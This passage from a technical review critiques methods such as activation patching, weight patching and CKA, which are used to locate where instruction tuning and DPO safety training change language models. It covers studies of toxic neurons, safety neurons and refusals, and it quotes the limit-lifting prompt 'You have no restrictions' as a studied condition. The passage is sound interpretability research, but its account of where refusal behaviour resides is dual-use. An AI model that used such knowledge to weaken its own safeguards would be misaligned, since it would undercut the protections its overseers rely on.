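Because the residual stream is a running sum, replacing all of it also carries over everything that earlier blocks added. Suppose training changed only layer 5 of a 32-layer model. Replacing the whole stream at every token, after layer 5 or any later layer, makes the base model reproduce the fine-tuned one exactly. Full recovery at layer 20 therefore shows only that the relevant changes happened at or before layer 20. The layers at which the recovered share rises are more informative.

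*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) studies Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from an Anthropic dataset, Chaudhury replaced the base model's hidden states one layer at a time and measured how much each patch raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Patching the middle layers had most of the effect, and patching the early and late layers had little. Chaudhury concludes that preference training acts through a narrow band of middle layers.

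The weak effect in late layers is odd. If each patch replaced the full residual stream at every token, a patch near the end should give almost the same score as the tuned model, because little of the base model's computation comes after it. Perhaps the patches covered only some token positions, or the middle-layer patches pushed the score well beyond the tuned model's. In either case, the peak would not show where training changed the model.

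Chaudhury also used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to test whether the length of the activation difference at each layer predicts the gain from patching. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, −0.18, so a larger difference at that layer went with a smaller gain. Chaudhury treats this as confirmation that layer 8 is the bottleneck. But LASSO tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the rest, and the differences at neighbouring layers are almost certainly correlated.

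In a third test, Chaudhury reduced the tuned model's layer 9 activations to their four largest singular components, and patching these had nearly the same effect as patching the full activations (161.6 against 160.3). The body of the paper gives the components' share of the variance as about 15 per cent, but the table gives a ratio of 0.986. If the higher figure is right, the four components may be mostly the average activation and a few massive activations, which differ little between texts. Reducing the base model's activations in the same way and patching them back would show how much of the effect comes from the distortion this reduction causes.

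### Where a change originates and where it takes effect

Patching the output of one block is more specific than patching the whole stream, but it still doesn't identify what training changed. Suppose layer 20 has always multiplied the value along some direction by 3, and fine-tuning makes layer 5 write 2 along that direction instead of 0. In the fine-tuned model, layer 20 then writes 6. Patching in that output is enough to restore the behaviour, even though fine-tuning didn't change layer 20's weights.

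| Component moved into the base model | Its activation | Its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | restores the behaviour | restore the behaviour |
| Layer 20 | restores the behaviour | have no effect |

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compare patching weights with patching activations to separate the source of a change from the place where it takes effect. They copy the weights of a single attention head or MLP neuron from an instruction-tuned model into its base model and run the patched model on the same input. They also patch the activation of the same component.

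Following an instruction affects a whole answer, so the probability of any one token is a poor score. The team instead scored patches using a direction in the residual stream. For an instruction such as writing in capital letters, they averaged the difference between the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction. They chose a middle-to-late layer where adding this direction to the base model best restored the behaviour. A patch's score is how closely it aligns the base model's residual stream at that layer with the direction, as a share of the gap between the two models.

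On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, the two methods selected mostly different components. Activation patching tended to select attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching tended to select neurons in the early ones. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that training made the change in the early neurons and that the heads collect and route the signal.

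They checked this by tracing which neurons supply the 20 highest-ranked heads. On average over six tasks, weight patching had also selected 35 per cent of the traced neurons. For the best-matching head, it had selected 54 per cent. Results were similar in Llama models with 8 billion and 13 billion parameters. This supports the proposed division of labour, although weight patching had not selected many of the traced neurons.

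The six tasks come from a larger benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The team left out the others because their directions were too weak to use, so the pattern may hold only for instructions that a single direction represents well. Moving one component's weights at a time also misses changes that work only in combination, like the paired changes to layers 5 and 20 described in the discussion of weight differences. The early neurons work partly in combination, since disabling a fairly small group could make performance collapse even though no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.

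### Ranking components by the size of their change

Asiaee's study tests the fifth premise most directly, because it ranks the same components by how much their activations changed and by the effect of patching them. Asiaee fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia models on 1,024 examples from one subject area. The candidates were 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks, and the score was the average log-probability of the reference answer. The table shows the share of the gap that the highest-ranked components recovered in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on biomedical questions.

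| Components ranked by | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching each one | 76% | 94% | 107% |
| Length of the activation difference | −80% | −71% | −16% |
| Random order | 4% | 4% | 44% |

The three components whose activations had changed most made the base model considerably worse. That result came from a single training run, but Asiaee also trained three models of 410 million parameters in each of three areas. On mathematics problems, ranking components by the size of the change again did worse than a random order. It did somewhat better than random on general multiple-choice questions, and nearly as well as patching on biomedical questions. So a large change sometimes marks an important component, but one can't know whether it does without patching.

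Experiments with a small artificial transformer show one way ranking by size can fail. Asiaee fine-tuned only three of its heads, and ranking by size identified all three, outperforming patching. Asiaee then added three distractor heads whose activations changed just as strongly, but scaled their outputs down to a twentieth. On a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match, ranking by size fell to 0.48, while a search that added one head at a time by patching scored 0.80.

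The language models learned something fairly simple. The reference answer ended with a marker that stops the text, and this marker alone accounted for 55 per cent of the gap in the larger model. In the smaller models it accounted for 89 per cent on multiple choice, about 60 per cent on biomedical questions and 6 per cent on mathematics. The smaller biomedical models answered "yes" to 99.7 per cent of test questions. On mathematics, where stopping mattered least, the top five components recovered only 34 per cent of the gap, compared with 93 per cent on multiple choice. The concentration in a few components may therefore reflect the simplicity of the change more than fine-tuning in general.

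Asiaee also trained small LoRA adapters on layers chosen from the patching scores and compared them with adapters of the same size on randomly chosen layers. On mathematics, the random layers did slightly better. In the other two areas, the chosen layers did better, but by less than the variation between runs. The comparison is somewhat biased against patching, because Asiaee chose the layers by their attention heads, although MLP blocks were often the highest-ranked components. Still, the result fits the distinction between source and place of effect, since patching an activation can restore a behaviour even if the weights that produce the activation aren't a good place to train it.

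### Layers with low similarity

As with norms, we can ask whether a layer with a low similarity score matters more to the output. Usama and Chang (2026) tested this in *The System Prompt Illusion* using CKA, which compares two sets of activations up to rotation and scale. They studied 17 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, comparing prompts within each model, not training runs. For each layer, they computed the CKA between activations with and without a system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before a user's message.

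They then ran the model with the system prompt but replaced the activations at five layers with those from the run without it. They did this for the five layers with the lowest CKA and, separately, for the five with the highest. They measured the fraction of output lines that looked like code on ten programming requests. Patching the low-CKA layers changed this fraction more in 16 of the 17 models. In the three largest models, the change was above 0.42, compared with less than 0.03 for the high-CKA layers.

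The gap is large, but the design almost guarantees some gap. Within one model, a CKA near 1 usually means the two sets of activations are nearly the same, so swapping them has little effect. The layers may also differ in depth. After a patch at an early layer, later layers can attend to the system prompt again, but few layers remain to do so after a patch near the end. Comparing patches of equal length at layers of similar depth would test whether CKA adds any information.

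Usama and Chang also found that safety instructions hardly lowered CKA. Only 7 per cent of layers fell below 0.95, compared with 50 per cent for instructions to adopt a persona. They conclude that safety prompts act only shallowly. However, a simple classifier could distinguish the kinds of prompt at every layer with at least 85 per cent accuracy, and the patching test measured code, not refusals. As in the opening example, a small change along one direction could be enough to produce a refusal. CKA also does not measure which way the activations move. The layer-by-layer profiles for restrictive instructions and for "You have no restrictions" had a correlation of 0.997, although the two are meant to produce opposite behaviour.

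### Toxic neurons

Research on toxic language shows that patching can reveal when a drop in activation is only part of the explanation. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium less toxic. They first trained a linear probe that separated toxic from harmless comments with 94 per cent accuracy. They then selected the 128 MLP neurons whose output vectors were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors promoted swear words or insults, and subtracting a single one from the last layer's activations made the model's text noticeably less toxic.

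DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Every parameter vector, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic neurons' activations, however, fell. A neuron with input weights $k$ has the activation $\sigma(k \cdot x)$, where $x$ is the residual stream and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. DPO added an offset $\delta$ to the stream, which lowered its dot product with $k$ for the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues traced the offset to tiny changes in the output vectors of many earlier neurons.

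The toxic neurons were therefore intact but less active. To confirm this, the team multiplied the input weights of just seven of them by 10 in the DPO model. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, with no loss in text quality. This shows that the neurons can still produce toxic language when activated strongly enough. But multiplying the input weights by 10 is a far stronger intervention than anything DPO did, so the result doesn't show that their lower activation made the DPO model less toxic.

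Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that second claim in four models. In each pre-DPO model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations and measured how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity this reproduced.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
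| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| Four large groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

The toxic neurons explain at most a quarter of DPO's effect, and very little of it in Llama and Gemma. Most of the effect comes from small shifts across the whole network. Between 52 and 58 per cent of all MLP neurons moved the residual stream away from the toxic direction, and the rest moved it closer. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that moved it away into four groups, based on whether a neuron's output vector points towards or away from the toxic direction and on the sign of its activation before DPO. Patching all four groups reproduced most or all of DPO's effect.

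Some figures exceed 100 per cent because the four groups contain every neuron that moved the stream the right way and none that moved it the wrong way. Patching them therefore leaves out the part of DPO's change that worked against the effect. The result establishes that the effect is spread across many neurons, but it is weaker evidence that the four groups are distinct mechanisms.

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55 per cent of Llama's neurons by 1 per cent each, in the direction that reduces toxicity, without using any information from the DPO model. Toxicity fell to 0.241, the same level that DPO reached, although the text matched reference continuations somewhat less well. Because each change was so small, a researcher looking for neurons with large changes would not have found any.

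### Safety neurons

Activation differences can nevertheless be a good source of candidates. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared three models after supervised fine-tuning with the same models after a further round of DPO on safety data. For each MLP neuron, they computed the root-mean-square difference between its activations in the two versions of the model on identical text. They then took the 20,000 neurons with the largest differences, 2.9 to 5.7 per cent of the total.

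They then tested these neurons during generation. For each new token, they ran the DPO model on the text so far and copied these neurons' activations into the supervised model, which then generated the token. A separate model gave more harmful answers higher scores.

| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | −2.4 | −7.6 | −8.2 |
| With 20,000 neurons patched | −12.0 | −13.3 | −12.6 |
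| DPO model | −11.8 | −13.5 | −13.6 |
| Share of the gap recovered | 102% | 97% | 81% |

Patching the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect. Chen and colleagues report that patching the chosen neurons restores over 90 per cent of DPO's safety. For Gemma, this is true of the ratio of the patched model's score to the DPO model's (12.6 to 13.6), but patching closed a smaller share of the gap between the supervised and DPO models. On HarmBench, a harder set of harmful requests, it closed between 71 and 82 per cent of the gap.

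The size of the difference worked so well here partly because Chen and colleagues fine-tuned with (IA)³, which leaves the original weights alone and learns only a multiplier for each activation. Each neuron kept its input and output vectors, so a unit of its activation contributed the same output in both models. Because they applied (IA)³ only to the MLP layers, the whole effect of DPO had to pass through the neurons they were ranking. Full fine-tuning would not guarantee either condition.

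The random neurons are also a fairly weak control, because their activations had changed less and so patching them altered less. A stricter test would patch the 20,000 neurons that changed most in a control fine-tune on harmless data. Both this study and Yang and colleagues' found that the effect of DPO is spread over tens of thousands of neurons.

### Mixed activations

The most serious objection to patching is that it can put the receiving model into a state it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, about $1.41r$ from the origin. They also found such departures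 in practice with three common intervention methods.

Some departures are harmless because they lie in directions that don't affect later layers, like the first coordinate in the opening example. Others can activate pathways that natural activations never use. The patched model may then behave as the researcher predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how either model normally works.

In Asiaee's mathematics models, patching all the attention heads recovered 74 per cent of the gap and patching heads and MLP blocks together recovered 100 per cent, but patching only the MLP blocks gave −161 per cent. The fine-tuned MLP outputs were evidently harmful without the attention outputs that normally accompany them. Someone who saw only the MLP result might have concluded that training had made the MLP blocks worse at mathematics.

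Changes of scale can also distort patching results. In the earlier example of a stream rescaled by 3, the block writes $(0, 6, 0, -3)$ instead of $(0, 2, 0, -1)$, although the two models behave identically. Inserting the larger output into the base model's stream of $(4, 2, -2, 1)$ gives $(4, 8, -2, -2)$ instead of $(4, 4, -2, 0)$. If the first two entries stand for two answers, the patch favours the second answer when the two should be tied. Checking the ratio of the models' norms first, and rescaling the inserted activations if necessary, removes this artefact when the change of scale is uniform.

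Three methods partly address the general objection. Grant and colleagues add a training loss that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced departures from natural activations without lowering accuracy. The loss applies to methods that learn which directions to patch, so it wouldn't directly help with swapping fixed components. A baseline of equally disruptive patches is more widely useful, as the random differences in Gemma 3 showed. Patching every candidate component at once also helps. In Asiaee's models this recovered between 99.7 and 101.3 per cent of the gap, so the full set of patches produced a state close to the fine-tuned model's.

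### Backup components

In some networks, when a component stops working, other components take over its role. Removing an important component may then change little, and a researcher would wrongly dismiss it. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, addresses this by repeating the search. The researchers used a linear probe to narrow about a million neurons to a thousand candidates. They then fixed each candidate at its average activation on safe requests and measured how far the probability of a refusal fell. After confirming a first set, they ran both steps again to find backup neurons.

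They used the average activation instead of zero because setting a neuron to zero can be unnatural and cause damage unrelated to safety. They also patched 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool to measure the baseline variation in refusal probability. Repeating the search finds backups that take over from single neurons, but testing neurons one at a time will probably still miss a backup spread thinly over thousands of neurons, as the effect of DPO on toxicity was.

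### Metrics, prompts and cost

A patching result also depends on the metric the researcher uses. In Asiaee's multiple-choice models, ranking components by log-probability gave an order unrelated to ranking them by accuracy, with correlations between −0.17 and 0. These models were no better than chance at choosing the right option, so accuracy measured little. In the toxicity studies, the same GPT-2 Medium scored 0.453 with one automatic classifier and 0.545 with another, so scores from the two classifiers aren't directly comparable.

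Rewording the prompt changed the rankings less than retraining the models did. When Asiaee reworded the instructions, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.99 on mathematics, 0.82 on multiple choice and 0.71 on biomedical questions. After retraining from a different seed with new calibration examples, the correlation between runs was 0.96 on mathematics but only 0.44 on multiple choice. A list of important components from one run may therefore describe that run better than it describes the training method, and the only way to find out is to repeat the analysis on several fine-tunes.

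Computing time limits how much patching is practical. Testing all 408 heads and MLP blocks of the 1.4-billion-parameter model took Asiaee 15 minutes on a single graphics card. Models have far more neurons than heads and blocks, and Sun and colleagues put the time for exact weight patching of every neuron on three graphics cards at about 25 hours for a 3-billion-parameter model, nearly six days for 8 billion and 20 days for 13 billion.

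They therefore use gradients to estimate the effect of all the patches at once, which takes between 5 and 28 seconds. Of the 1,000 neurons that exact patching ranked highest, the estimate identified 80 per cent in the smallest model but only 49 per cent in the largest. Exact patching of the estimate's top candidates can remove false positives, but it can't recover important neurons that the estimate missed.
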